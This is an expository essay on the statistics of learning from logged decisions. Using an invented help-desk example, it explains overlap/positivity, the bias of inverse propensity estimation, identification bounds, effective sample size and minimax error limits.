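# Overlap and positivity limits on learning from logged decisions

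## Logged decisions and the hope of improving on them

A decision log is a record of cases that a person, a rule or a piece of software has already dealt with. Hospitals log treatments and recoveries, lenders log loans and repayments, and websites log the pages they show visitors. Statisticians and computer scientists use these logs to evaluate ways of deciding that nobody has yet put into practice (off-policy evaluation) and to search for better ones (off-policy learning). This is attractive because it requires no new trials, but a log contains outcomes only for the actions that were taken. Overlap, which many statisticians call positivity, is the condition that whoever or whatever made the logged decisions had some chance of taking every action one now wants to evaluate. Where overlap fails, adding more entries of the same kind does not help.

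### What a log holds

A log entry records a context, an action, a reward, and sometimes a propensity. The context is what the decider knew about the case when choosing, such as a patient's age and blood pressure or a customer's complaint. The action is what the decider did. The reward is the outcome expressed as a number, such as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The propensity is the probability with which the decider chose that action in that context.

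Each log entry lacks the outcomes of the actions not taken. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2017), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, give the example of film recommendation, where a site gets feedback on the film it suggested to a user but not on any other film. A contextual bandit is this setting of one context, one action and one reward at a time. Medical statisticians had met the same problem long before. In *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) defined two possible responses for each patient, one with treatment and one without. Since a patient either gets the treatment or does not, one of the two is always missing from the data, and they called the estimation of treatment effects "in a sense" a missing data problem.

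An invented example shows the gap in numbers. A help desk has closed 10,000 tickets of one kind. For each ticket, it chose one of four responses at random with fixed probabilities, then recorded a 1 if the customer's problem went away and a 0 if it did not.

| Action | Probability that the desk chose it | Expected tickets in the log | Expected successes in the log | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
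| Refund | 0.90 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 0.50 |
| Repair | 0.09 | 900 | 540 | 0.60 |
| Call-back | 0.01 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 |
| Replacement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

The desk doesn't know the values in the last column. It has to estimate success rates from its tickets, and it has no replacement tickets. Its overall success rate is 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.09 × 0.60 + 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.511. The numbers in this example were chosen so that the better an action works, the less often the desk chooses it. A desk with better habits would presumably have less to gain, but it would still have no data on any action it never tried.

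### Overlap

A policy is any way of choosing actions, including one that chooses at random. The logging policy is the rule, person or system that chose the actions in the log, and μ(a | x) stands for the probability that it takes action a in context x, which is the propensity. The target policy is the new way of choosing that one wants to evaluate or learn, and π(a | x) is its probability for the same action in the same context. The value of a policy is the average reward it would earn if somebody used it:

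V(π) = average over contexts x of Σₐ π(a | x) · q(x, a)

Here q(x, a) is the mean reward of action a in context x. The help desk's tickets are all of one kind, so the context can be ignored and the value is a weighted average of success rates.

Suppose the desk considers refunding half its tickets and repairing the other half. The value of that policy is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.55, a modest gain over 0.511. Averaging the logged rewards would not give this figure, because the log has too many refunds and too few repairs. The importance weight, w(x, a) = π(a | x) / μ(a | x), corrects this imbalance. Each refund ticket gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.90, about 0.56; each repair ticket gets 0.5 / 0.09, about 5.6; and each call-back ticket gets zero. The inverse propensity estimator multiplies each logged reward by its weight and averages the results.

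If the desk instead considers sending every customer a replacement, the value is 0.80 and the weight is 1 / 0. Overlap excludes this case by requiring μ(a | x) to be above zero wherever π(a | x) is above zero. An action that violates this requirement is called an unsupported action. Overlap depends on both policies, so the desk's log has it for the half-and-half policy, which never sends replacements, but lacks it for any policy that sends a replacement for even one ticket in a thousand. Some results need strict overlap, meaning that propensities stay above a fixed floor. A floor of 0.01 keeps every importance weight at or below 100.

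The condition entered the study of causes and effects in a slightly different form. Rosenbaum and Rubin had two treatments, and they defined the propensity score e(x) as the probability that a patient with recorded characteristics x receives treatment 1. They then called the assignment of treatments "strongly ignorable" if it met two requirements:

- given x, which treatment a patient receives is independent of the patient's two possible responses;
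- 0 < e(x) < 1 for every x.

The independence requirement rules out confounding, in which a cause missing from the log affects both the action and the outcome. The inequality is overlap. It has two sides because Rosenbaum and Rubin wanted to estimate the average difference between two treatments over a whole population, which requires outcomes of both treatments for every kind of patient. They proved that under strong ignorability, patients with the same propensity score but different treatments can serve as controls for each other, so patients with a certain x have no controls if they all receive treatment 1.

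They also assumed that a patient's response depends only on that patient's own treatment. A help desk with twelve replacement units in stock would violate this assumption, because the thirteenth customer's outcome depends on what the first twelve received.

### Logs with probabilities and logs without

Some software chooses its action at random and logs the probability of that action, called its propensity. Recommendation systems can do this easily. An analyst with such a log knows the exact propensities and can use them to compute importance weights. When software follows a fixed rule, the propensities are also known, but they are all 1 or 0, so the log provides evidence only about the action the rule chose in each context.

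Logs of human decisions don't record probabilities. A doctor writes down the drug she chose, but not how likely she was to choose another. Rosenbaum and Rubin distinguished randomised trials, where the propensity score is a known function, from other studies, where it is "almost always unknown" and the analyst has to estimate it, perhaps with a logistic model fitted to the same records. In a well-run trial the analyst also knows that x includes everything that went into the choice of treatment, but with human decisions nobody can usually be sure of that.

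Without stored probabilities, an analyst also cannot tell whether an action was impossible or just very unlikely. If the help desk's true propensity for replacement were one in 100,000, a log of 10,000 tickets would still contain no replacements about nine times out of ten. A much longer log would eventually contain some, but only if the propensity is above zero. To find out, someone has to ask the staff if they were ever allowed to send a replacement.

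### The hope, and who holds it

A system that only copies people's decisions will tend to reproduce their mistakes, but logs that record outcomes also contain information about which decisions worked. At the help desk, repairs succeeded 60 times in 100 and refunds 50 times. A learner that picks this up could do better than the staff without any new tickets, even if no one there had noticed the difference. Learning from logs also reduces the need to try out new policies on real people, which Wang and colleagues point out exposes users to an untested policy and does not scale to evaluating many candidates.

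*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the most prominent recent argument that AI can surpass human ability by learning from outcomes in the world. The paper argues that imitating people can make an AI competent at many tasks but probably not superhuman, because existing human data do not contain new theorems or technologies. Human ratings also limit what an AI can learn, because a rater who scores a plan before anyone has carried it out cannot reward a strategy whose merit she does not see. Silver and Sutton therefore want AI to learn by trial and error from "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment itself, such as exam results, a resting heart rate or the measured strength of a material.

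Only part of this argument carries over to logs of what other people did, even though hospital files, for example, are full of such signals. Silver and Sutton are writing about an agent's own trials. They define experience as "data that is generated by the agent interacting with its environment", and their examples fit the definition. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs written by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof-checking system. Silver and Sutton also expect agents to explore and to find strategies that might never occur to a person. Measured outcomes remove the risk that a human rater undervalues a good action, but they give no information about an action that nobody took. The help desk's rewards are fully grounded, but its log has no data on replacement.

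An agent's own trials do not fill that row automatically either. An agent that settled on refunds in its first week and never tried anything else would build up a log with the same hole. But the agent can send out twenty replacements to see what happens, which the reader of somebody else's log cannot do. On-policy data comes from running the same policy that is being evaluated or trained, so overlap holds trivially. Collecting it takes time and carries risk. Silver and Sutton concede that physical trials are slow, that a new drug still needs tests that cannot be finished overnight, and that this may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself.

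Both men have since started companies on this basis. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reported that the company was valued at $5 billion and was pursuing superintelligence with the methods DeepMind used for games. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, its agents are to learn by trial and error in simulations, and Silver has compared human data to a fossil fuel that provided a shortcut. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they say that they want agents that learn continuously from their own experience, and that the world is far more complex than any simulator. The two companies seem to differ on how well a simulation can stand in for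 the world, but neither plan, as these accounts describe it, makes much use of other people's records.

Forecasting researchers do train models on past records, and their results are the easiest to misread. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small language model on questions from a prediction market. They estimated from a trading simulation that its bets would have returned over 10 per cent, which would mean beating the humans who set the prices. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a larger model entirely offline on 5,120 past events with recorded outcomes, hiding all news published after each question's date. They measured its forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared error of the stated probabilities, on which always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. On 293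 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus, training lowered the score from 0.247 to 0.179. A model of the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211.

These are good results, but they come from logged outcomes and provide little evidence about learning from logged decisions. A model's forecast doesn't affect how an election or a court ruling turns out. Turtel and colleagues reward a forecast p with log(p) if the event happened and log(1 − p) if it did not, so one recorded outcome is enough to score every possible forecast. In training, their model made four forecasts for each event, and all four were scored against the same outcome. When a help desk refunds a ticket, however, the recorded outcome can score only the refund, not the other responses the help desk could have chosen.

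Searching for evidence before a forecast is different, because the agent does choose actions there. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *FutureWorld* that a system never learns what to look up by training on old questions with pre-collected news. Their agent instead searches the live web, gives a probability for an event the next day, and receives its reward once the outcome is available. It therefore learns from its own trials, in Silver and Sutton's sense. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also let their agent run its own searches, but on more than 2,100 questions that had already resolved, with a filter meant to exclude later information. Their agent outperformed the four commercial models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

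The hope of improving on other people's logged decisions arises most often in medicine. The reference list of *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) includes studies on sepsis, mechanical ventilation, sedation, and glucose control after heart surgery, as well as a 2025 JAMA study on when to start the drug vasopressin in septic shock. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) describes a training environment built from past patient records, in which a language model asks for information about a patient and then recommends a treatment. After training, the researchers' small model earned a higher reward than GPT-5.2. This is not evidence that patients would live longer, because the reward measures information gathering, treatment selection and reasoning, and the researchers call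 it only partially verifiable.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to records of AI experiments. A language model uses the results of past experiments to predict the results of new proposals, and those predictions become the reward in training, so nobody has to run every proposal. Because the predictions stand in for outcomes missing from the records, the value of the training depends on how accurate they are.

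A help desk manager might use the log to consider moving tickets from refund to repair, call-back or replacement. All three changes would raise the success rate, but the log has 900 tickets relevant to the move to repair, 100 to call-back and none to replacement. Which improvements can a manager identify from a log, and which need new trials?

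## Why an action that was never taken cannot be evaluated

The manager cannot use the help desk's log to evaluate replacements, however long the log gets. The proof is a few lines long and applies to every method that uses only the log.

### Two worlds with the same log

Imagine two versions of the invented help desk. In one, a replacement solves the customer's problem 80 times in 100. In the other, it never does. Everything else is the same: the customers, the probabilities with which staff choose each action, and the success rates of refunds, repairs and call-backs. The probability of any particular log is a product with one factor for each ticket:

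p(x) · μ(a | x) · p(r | x, a)

Here p(x) is the probability of the context and p(r | x, a) is the probability of the reward given the context and the action. The two desks differ only in p(r | x, a) for replacements. Since μ is zero for replacements, that factor never appears in the probability of a logged ticket, so every possible log is equally probable at both desks.

Any method that estimates the value of always sending a replacement receives input with the same distribution in both worlds, so its output has the same distribution too. The true value is 0.80 in one world and 0 in the other, so an estimate that is within 0.40 of the truth in one world is at least 0.40 away from it in the other. This holds whether the log contains 10,000 tickets or ten billion.

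Statisticians would say that the value of this policy is not identified. Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, call a value identified if the joint distribution of logged rewards, contexts and actions determines it uniquely. In other words, infinite logged data would be enough to learn it. The value of the half-refund, half-repair policy is identified, but the value of any policy that sends replacements is not.

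*From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026), a theoretical paper on multi-step reasoning, gives a general version of the argument and two ways around the problem. One is to assume a link between the unsupported actions and the supported ones. The other is to collect new data from a policy that gives the unsupported actions some probability. More samples from the old policy do not help. Liu and Xiong (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, where they train a program that decides which AI agent to call next. Their exact formula for the difference in value between two policies holds with or without overlap, but without overlap, recorded runs of the old policy are not enough to estimate all the formula's terms.

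Narita and colleagues studied coupons at Mercari, an online marketplace that used a fixed rule to decide which customers got one. Customers just on either side of the rule's boundary are nearly alike, so if average rewards change smoothly with the context, comparing the two groups gives the coupon's effect near the boundary. To extend this to all customers, they assume that the difference in average reward between any two actions is the same in every context. This assumption is much stronger than smoothness, and where it fails, their estimate describes only customers near the boundary. They predicted that giving coupons to more customers would raise revenue by more than the coupons cost. The method needs every action to appear somewhere in the log, so the help desk can't use it.

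### The inverse propensity estimator counts missing rewards as zero

A method can still print a number for an unsupported action. The inverse propensity estimator does so without any warning. For a log of n entries it is

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ, aᵢ) · rᵢ

where w is the importance weight. For the half-and-half policy, the 4,500 successful refunds each count 0.56 and the 540 successful repairs each count 5.6. That adds up to 2,500 + 3,000 = 5,500, and dividing by 10,000 tickets gives the correct value of 0.55.

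The estimator is unbiased under overlap, meaning that its average over many logs equals the true value. Two lines show why:

E[V̂(π)] = average over x of Σ μ(a | x) · [π(a | x) / μ(a | x)] · q(x, a), summing over actions with μ(a | x) > 0

= average over x of Σ π(a | x) · q(x, a), summing over the same actions

The propensities cancel. Under overlap, the sum includes every action that the target policy may take, so it equals V(π). Without overlap, the unsupported actions are missing from the sum, and the bias is exactly what they would have contributed:

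bias = − average over x of Σ π(a | x) · q(x, a), summing over actions with μ(a | x) = 0

This is Proposition 1 of *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020). Consider a policy that repairs 70 per cent of tickets and replaces 30 per cent. Its true value is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.66. The estimator returns 0.42 on average because it leaves out the 0.24 that replacements would contribute.

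Collecting more tickets makes the estimate settle more firmly on 0.42. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, note that a larger log reduces variance but not bias. In their extreme case, the log contains only actions that the target policy would never take. Every weight is then zero, so the estimate is always zero and, having no variance, would look perfect to an analyst who judged it by its spread.

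Leaving a term out of a sum is the same as setting it to zero, so the estimator in effect gives every unsupported action a reward of zero. Whether zero is a good or a bad reward depends on how someone chose to write the outcomes down. The help desk could just as well record 0 for a success and −1 for a failure, which subtracts 1 from every reward and leaves the true ranking of policies unchanged. The estimates do not keep their ranking:

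| Policy | True success rate | Average estimate, rewards 1 and 0 | Average estimate, rewards 0 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current habits | 0.511 | 0.511 | −0.489 |
| Always repair | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| Repair 70%, replace 30% | 0.66 | 0.42 | −0.28 |
| Always replace | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The estimator gives every replacement a value of zero, so always replacing ranks last with rewards of 1 and 0, where zero is the worst possible reward, and first with rewards of 0 and −1, where zero is the best. The second ranking happens to be correct, but the estimates would be the same if replacements never worked.

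Sachdeva and colleagues saw this effect in an experiment. They turned labelled images and credit-card records into artificial decision logs, set every propensity below 0.01 to zero, and trained policies on the result. When they shifted the rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0, learning with the inverse propensity estimator became much worse.

A common variant, the self-normalised estimator, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of tickets, so adding a constant to every reward no longer changes how it ranks policies. For the policy with 30 per cent replacements it gives 4,200 / 7,000 = 0.60, the success rate of repairs. This result assumes, again without evidence, that replacements work exactly as well as the rest of the policy. For always replacing, it gives 0 / 0. The estimator in effect evaluates a different policy, one that never uses the unsupported actions.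 *DOLCE* (2025) raises a similar problem with trimming, which drops the cases where overlap fails. Trimming stabilises the estimate but usually changes the population it describes, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know about the dropped cases.

### What this does to a learner

A learner that compares many policies and keeps the one with the highest estimate needs overlap for all of them. Neural network policies usually give every action at least a tiny probability, so overlap would require the logging policy to have done the same in every context. Sachdeva and colleagues consider this unrealistic for systems with many actions, such as a film recommender with a large catalogue.

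Their Theorem 1 puts a size on the damage. Call the probability that a policy picks an unsupported action, averaged over contexts, its unsupported share. Take any set of candidate policies that includes the logging policy. The theorem holds that there are rewards for which a learner with unlimited data can choose a policy that falls short of the best one by at least

(highest possible reward − lowest possible reward) × largest unsupported share among the candidates

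The proof constructs such rewards by giving every supported action the lowest reward and every unsupported action the highest. The estimator counts all of the logging policy's low rewards, but for the other candidates it counts only the rewards from supported actions. It therefore ranks the logging policy first, although the candidate with the largest share of unsupported actions is better by the amount in the formula.

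This argument works when rewards are never negative, and the opposite construction gives the same bound when they are never positive. If rewards can have either sign, the formula overstates the loss. With rewards between −1 and 1, one supported action and one unsupported action, it gives a loss of 2. The learner can lose at most 1, because it avoids the unsupported action only if the supported one earns at least zero, and prefers it only if the supported one earns at most zero. The theorem still matters in practice, since a loss of half the reward range is very large.

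Sachdeva and colleagues illustrate the theorem with rewards between −1 and 0, a good policy worth −0.1 and a bad one worth −0.7. If the bad policy takes unsupported actions 60 per cent of the time and each of them earns −1, these actions account for −0.6 of its value. The estimator drops that part and scores the bad policy at −0.1, the same as the good one. If the unsupported share is any larger, the bad policy can score higher than the good one, and no amount of training data corrects this. Techniques that limit extreme importance weights do not help either, because they reduce variance and the error here is bias.

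### Bounds that need no further assumptions

An analyst can report a range instead of guessing. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) splits a policy's value into the part earned where overlap holds, which can be identified from the log, and the part earned where it fails. If every reward lies between a known minimum and maximum, the unidentified part lies between those two limits multiplied by the share of the policy's decisions without overlap. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990.

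For the policy that repairs 70 per cent of tickets and replaces 30 per cent, the identified part is 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.42. Replacements add 0 if they never work and 0.30 if they always do, so the policy's value is between 0.42 and 0.72. That range includes the true value, 0.66, but also the desk's current 0.511 and the 0.60 it would get from always repairing. The manager therefore cannot tell from the log whether the new policy is better or worse than either.

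A longer log makes the estimates of the two ends of the range more precise but doesn't bring the ends closer together. The standard error of the lower end (the typical size of its random error) is about 0.011 with 900 repair tickets and would be about 0.001 with 90,000. The distance between the ends would still be 0.30, because it equals the unsupported share times the range of possible rewards. For always replacing, the bounds are 0 and 1, the same as without the log.

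The bounds can still be useful. A policy that repairs 90 per cent of tickets and replaces the other 10 per cent is worth at least 0.54 even if replacements never work, which beats 0.511. Any mixture of the two with less than about 15 per cent replacements is also guaranteed to beat 0.511. Apart from sampling error, a manager could be sure from the log alone that such a policy would be an improvement. But always repairing guarantees 0.60, and swapping any repair for a replacement lowers the guaranteed value, so there is never a reason, based on the log alone, to send a replacement rather than do a repair.

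The width of the bounds also depends on the range of possible rewards. A success rate must lie between 0 and 1, but profit has no obvious minimum or maximum, and if either is missing, the bounds are infinite on at least one side. Khan and colleagues get narrower bounds by assuming that outcomes change smoothly from one kind of case to the next, but the log cannot confirm that assumption where it has no data.

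### The average importance weight

Fortunately, an analyst can detect the problem before trusting an estimate. If the logged propensities are right and overlap holds, the importance weights should average 1, up to chance. The reason is the same cancellation as before, with the rewards left out: μ times π / μ is π, and the probabilities of all the actions that the target policy may take add up to 1. If some of those actions are unsupported, their probabilities are missing and the average falls short. Theorem 2 of Sachdeva and colleagues gives the exact relation:

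expected average weight + unsupported share = 1

For the policy with 30 per cent replacements, the 900 repair tickets each get a weight of 0.7 / 0.09, about 7.8, and every other ticket gets zero. The weights add up to 7,000, so their average over the 10,000 tickets is 0.7. This falls short of 1 by 0.3, the policy's share of replacements. The calculation uses only the propensity of each logged action and the probability that the target policy gives to it, so the desk could run it before it knows how any ticket turned out.

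The test has several blind spots:

- Chance moves the average. In a log of 10,000 tickets it would typically land within about 0.02 of 0.7 for the policy above. For a policy that calls every customer back, it could easily be 0.9 or 1.1 although overlap holds, because about 100 tickets carry all the weight.
- Wrong propensities also move it. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016), which describes a test-bed built from logs of banner advertising, uses the average weight to check whether a system logged its propensities correctly. Two faults can cancel out. If the help desk's software logged 0.09 for repairs when the true figure was 0.13, the average would be about 1.01 and the missing replacements would not show.
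- A small overall shortfall can come from one kind of case. If 2 per cent of tickets are of a kind for which the target policy uses only unsupported actions, the average is 0.98, and the estimate for those tickets is worthless.
- It does not detect confounding. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) shows that the weights still average 1 in a confounded log if the analyst estimates the propensities from that log. Suppose staff offer repairs mainly to customers who sound handy with tools, and nobody writes this down. Repairs would look better than they are for everyone else, and the test would raise no alarm.

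The last point matters most for records of human decisions, where propensities are nearly always estimates. If the propensities are accurate, an average weight well below 1 is strong evidence of a gap in overlap. An average of 1 is much weaker evidence that the log can support an evaluation.

### Actions that could not occur and actions that did not

All of this assumes that the propensity of replacement is known to be zero. Epidemiologists distinguish structural gaps, where an action could not have occurred, from chance gaps, where it could have but did not in this sample. Both leave the action missing from the log, so the log alone cannot establish that the propensity is zero. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, treat structural gaps as a problem of identification and chance gaps as a problem of estimation. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues*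 (2025) gives illegal treatments and treatments that would harm a particular patient as examples of structural gaps.

Zivich and colleagues construct a sample of 15 people who share the same recorded characteristics and all received the treatment. They describe two populations it could have come from. In one, such people always receive the treatment. In the other, each has a 1 per cent chance of going untreated. Zivich and colleagues call the sample "unlucky" in the second case, but 15 such people would all be treated about 86 per cent of the time. Nobody can tell from the 15 records which population they came from, and Zivich and colleagues say that deciding requires background knowledge or assumptions.

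The size of the log can still be used to estimate an upper limit on how common the missing action was. If the help desk's propensity for replacement had been above about three in 10,000, a log of 10,000 tickets would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of containing at least one replacement. A manager who finds none can therefore be fairly confident that the propensity was lower than three in 10,000.

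The manager's next step depends on whether the gap is structural. If the gap is due to chance, the desk can wait for more tickets, although at such low propensities the wait would be very long. For a structural gap, Zivich and colleagues list other options: leave the affected people out of the question, ask about a policy that avoids the missing action, report bounds, or rely on a model. They also describe a case between the two kinds. Doctors sometimes give penicillin to allergic patients by mistake, so the propensity is above zero. The gap is still structural for practical purposes, and few people would want to evaluate a policy of giving it to them more often.

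That example suggests that an action's absence from the log can be evidence that it is bad, but only if we know something about why people avoided it. People often avoid an action because it is bad, and Sachdeva and colleagues expect logging policies to give zero probability mostly to actions with low rewards. This is reasonable for doctors and allergies because we know something about the doctors, but someone who assumed it of the help desk would reject the best action available. The log is the same whether staff never send replacements because the product is out of production or because a manager banned them years ago to save postage. In the first case the gap doesn't matter, but in the second, how well replacements work may be the most valuable thing to find out.

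## Why rarely taken actions need so much data

The invented help desk's log has call-backs in about 100 of its 10,000 tickets but no replacements. Overlap therefore holds for a policy of calling every customer back, and the inverse propensity estimator is unbiased for that policy. But the desk has only one log, and the likely error of a single estimate depends on how often the desk took the action.

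### The variance of the inverse propensity estimator

The estimator averages n products w · r, one for each ticket. If the tickets are independent, its variance is the variance of one product divided by n:

Var(V̂) = (1/n) · (E[w² r²] − V(π)²)

The logging policy takes each action with probability μ, so

E[w² r²] = average over x of Σₐ μ(a | x) · [π(a | x) / μ(a | x)]² · E[r² | x, a]

= average over x of Σₐ [π(a | x)² / μ(a | x)] · E[r² | x, a]

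In the proof that the estimator is unbiased, μ cancels, but the variance depends on the squared weight, so one μ stays in the denominator. For a policy that always takes the same action, the variance is roughly E[r²] / (nμ), so an action ten times rarer needs a log ten times longer for the same accuracy.

Under "always call back", each call-back ticket has a weight of 1 / 0.01 = 100. Rewards are 0 or 1, so r² equals r and E[w² r²] is 0.70 / 0.01 = 70. The estimate's variance is then (70 − 0.49) / 10,000 = 0.00695, and its standard error is √0.00695 = 0.083. The true success rate is 0.70, but about one log in three would give an estimate below 0.62 or above 0.78.

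Part of this error is avoidable. The plain, unweighted average of the 100 call-back tickets has a standard error of √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) = 0.046. The weighted estimator does worse because it divides the number of successful call-backs by 100, the expected number of call-backs, rather than by the actual number. If chance produces 110 call-backs and 77 of them succeed, the weighted estimate is 0.77, while the plain average is still 0.70. Of the 69.51 in the numerator of the variance, 48.51 comes from the random number of call-backs and only 21 from variation in customers' outcomes.

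The table shows both estimators for an action with a true success rate of 0.70 in a log of 10,000 tickets. The last column gives the number of tickets the log would need to bring the plain average's standard error down to 0.01.

| Propensity | Expected tickets with the action | Standard error, weighted | Standard error, plain average | Tickets needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.026 | 0.014 | 21,000 |
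| 0.01 | 100 | 0.083 | 0.046 | 210,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.264 | 0.145 | 2,100,000 |

At a propensity of 0.001, the weighted estimator also returns an impossible success rate, above 1, in about one log in ten.

No formula can remove the error left in the plain average, because the information is missing from the data. Suppose call-backs work 70% of the time at one help desk and 60% of the time at another, and the desks are otherwise identical. Only the call-back tickets help to tell them apart. An analyst who knew these were the only two possibilities, and who applied the best possible test to 100 call-back tickets, would still name the wrong desk about one time in seven. With 900 such tickets, the error rate would be less than one in a thousand.

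### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would carry as much information as the weighted log. The usual formula is

(Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

Under a policy of always calling back, 100 tickets have a weight of 100 and the rest have zero, so the effective sample size is 10,000² / (100 × 100²) = 100. It is about 3,270 for refunding half the tickets and repairing the other half. For the desk's current habits, every weight is 1 and the effective sample size is the full 10,000.

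An analyst can compute the effective sample size before seeing any outcomes, but it measures only precision. The policy that repairs 70 per cent of tickets and replaces 30 per cent has an effective sample size of 900, which looks adequate even though the log has no information about replacements.

A large log can have a small effective sample size. *Clipped or Unclipped?* (2026) uses a recommendation log of 12,357,200 impressions (items shown to users) to learn about a policy that shows items at random. The largest importance weight is 12,500, and the effective sample size is roughly 20,000 impressions, or 0.16 per cent of the log.

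### Self-normalising and doubly robust estimation

Two common estimators remove most of the avoidable error at little or no cost in bias. One is the self-normalised estimator:

V̂ = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

For the policy of always calling back, this estimator is the average reward of the call-back tickets, so its standard error is 0.046. Its estimates always stay within the range of the logged rewards. It generally has a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows. If three cases carry nearly all the weight, however, its estimate is close to the average reward of those three cases.

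The doubly robust estimator starts from a reward model r̂(x, a), which predicts the reward of any action in any context, and uses the log to correct it:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) · r̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ · (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

Suppose the manager has no model and guesses that call-backs work half the time. The 70 successes are each 0.5 above the guess and the 30 failures are each 0.5 below it, so the differences sum to 20. Multiplying by the weight of 100 and dividing by 10,000 gives a correction of 0.20, so the estimate is 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70. The standard error is 0.050 even though the guess was poor, because the random number of call-backs now multiplies only the guess's error of 0.20 instead of the whole success rate of 0.70.

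If the logged propensities are right, this estimator is unbiased whatever the model predicts. Even a perfect model would only lower its standard error to 0.046, because customers' outcomes would still vary and the weights would multiply that variation. Wang and colleagues also note that when rewards are noisy, large weights can give the doubly robust estimator a high variance even if its reward model is perfect.

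### The lower bound for any estimator

Wang and colleagues use a minimax bound to determine whether some other estimator could do much better. They measure error by the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the squared bias. An estimator's worst-case error is its error on the rewards where it performs worst. The minimax error is the lowest worst-case error of any estimator, so no method can guarantee a lower error.

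They hold the contexts, the logging policy and the target policy fixed, and let only the rewards vary. In every context, an action's average reward must lie between 0 and a known maximum R, and the variance of its reward must be at most σ². Both limits may depend on the context and the action. If contexts are so varied that none ever recurs, and the log is long enough, then

minimax error ≥ E[w² (σ² + R²)] / (700 n)

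The average is over the logging policy's choices, so the squared weights again leave one propensity in the denominator.

The σ² part comes from noise in the outcomes. The R² part remains even if the context and action fully determine every outcome. In the proof, each pair of context and action has a fixed reward, either 0 or the maximum, assigned at random. Since no context recurs, the analyst sees each pair at most once. The log therefore looks just as it would if every outcome were a coin toss, so estimation is as hard as with real noise.

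Wang and colleagues then compare this floor with the error of the doubly robust estimator, which splits into

(1/n) · ( E[w² σ²] + variance between contexts of the policy's average reward + average over x of Var[w · (r̂ − q)] )

where q is the true mean reward. If the model's predictions stay between 0 and R, this total is at most a constant times E[w² (σ² + R²)] / n. The inverse propensity estimator is the special case in which the model predicts zero everywhere, so the same limit applies to it. Both estimators therefore match the lower bound up to a constant factor, and in the worst case no method can improve on their dependence on n or on the propensities.

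The lower bound matches the inverse propensity estimator's error only up to a constant, and that constant can be large. Suppose a help desk had 100,000 endlessly varied tickets and called customers back with propensity 0.01 on each one. The lower bound would guarantee only that the typical error is at least about 0.001, while the inverse propensity estimator's standard error would be 0.026. The theorem establishes how error grows as actions become rarer, not how large it is in a particular log. The choice of estimator still matters in practice. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the doubly robust estimator easily beat the inverse propensity estimator.

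The R² part of the bound also depends on contexts not repeating, so it disappears in the invented help desk, which has a single kind of ticket. Earlier work that Wang and colleagues cite showed that the minimax error in that case is proportional to E[w² σ²] / n. Plain averages achieve this error and the inverse propensity estimator does not, which accounts for the gap between 0.046 and 0.083. Wang and colleagues argue that varied contexts are more common in practice, since real records usually describe each case in too much detail for an analyst to average over identical ones.

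### When an action is too rare to estimate at all

The lower bound of Wang and colleagues applies only to logs that are long enough, and how long depends on how extreme the weights are. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits*, drop that condition for the simpler problem of one context and a limited set of actions. With known propensities and rewards between 0 and 1, they show that the minimax error at every log length is, up to constants,

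(total target probability of the actions in S)² + (1/n) Σ π(a)² / μ(a), summing over the actions not in S

S is the set of actions that are too rare to estimate. It is chosen by an optimisation over the weights and always consists of the actions with the largest weights. The log contains so little information about these actions that the error is as large as if the analyst had ignored their data. Ma and colleagues show that an estimator can score every action in S as zero and still be optimal up to a constant factor.

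For a policy that always takes one action, the analyst can either ignore the log and accept an error of 1 (the whole reward range) or use it and accept an error of 1 / (nμ). For the desk's call-backs, the second error is 1 / 100, so they stay out of S. For an action with a propensity of one in 100,000, it would be 10, so the analyst would do better to ignore the log. The two errors are equal at nμ = 1, where the log should contain about one case of the action. Just above that point, an estimate is possible but very imprecise.

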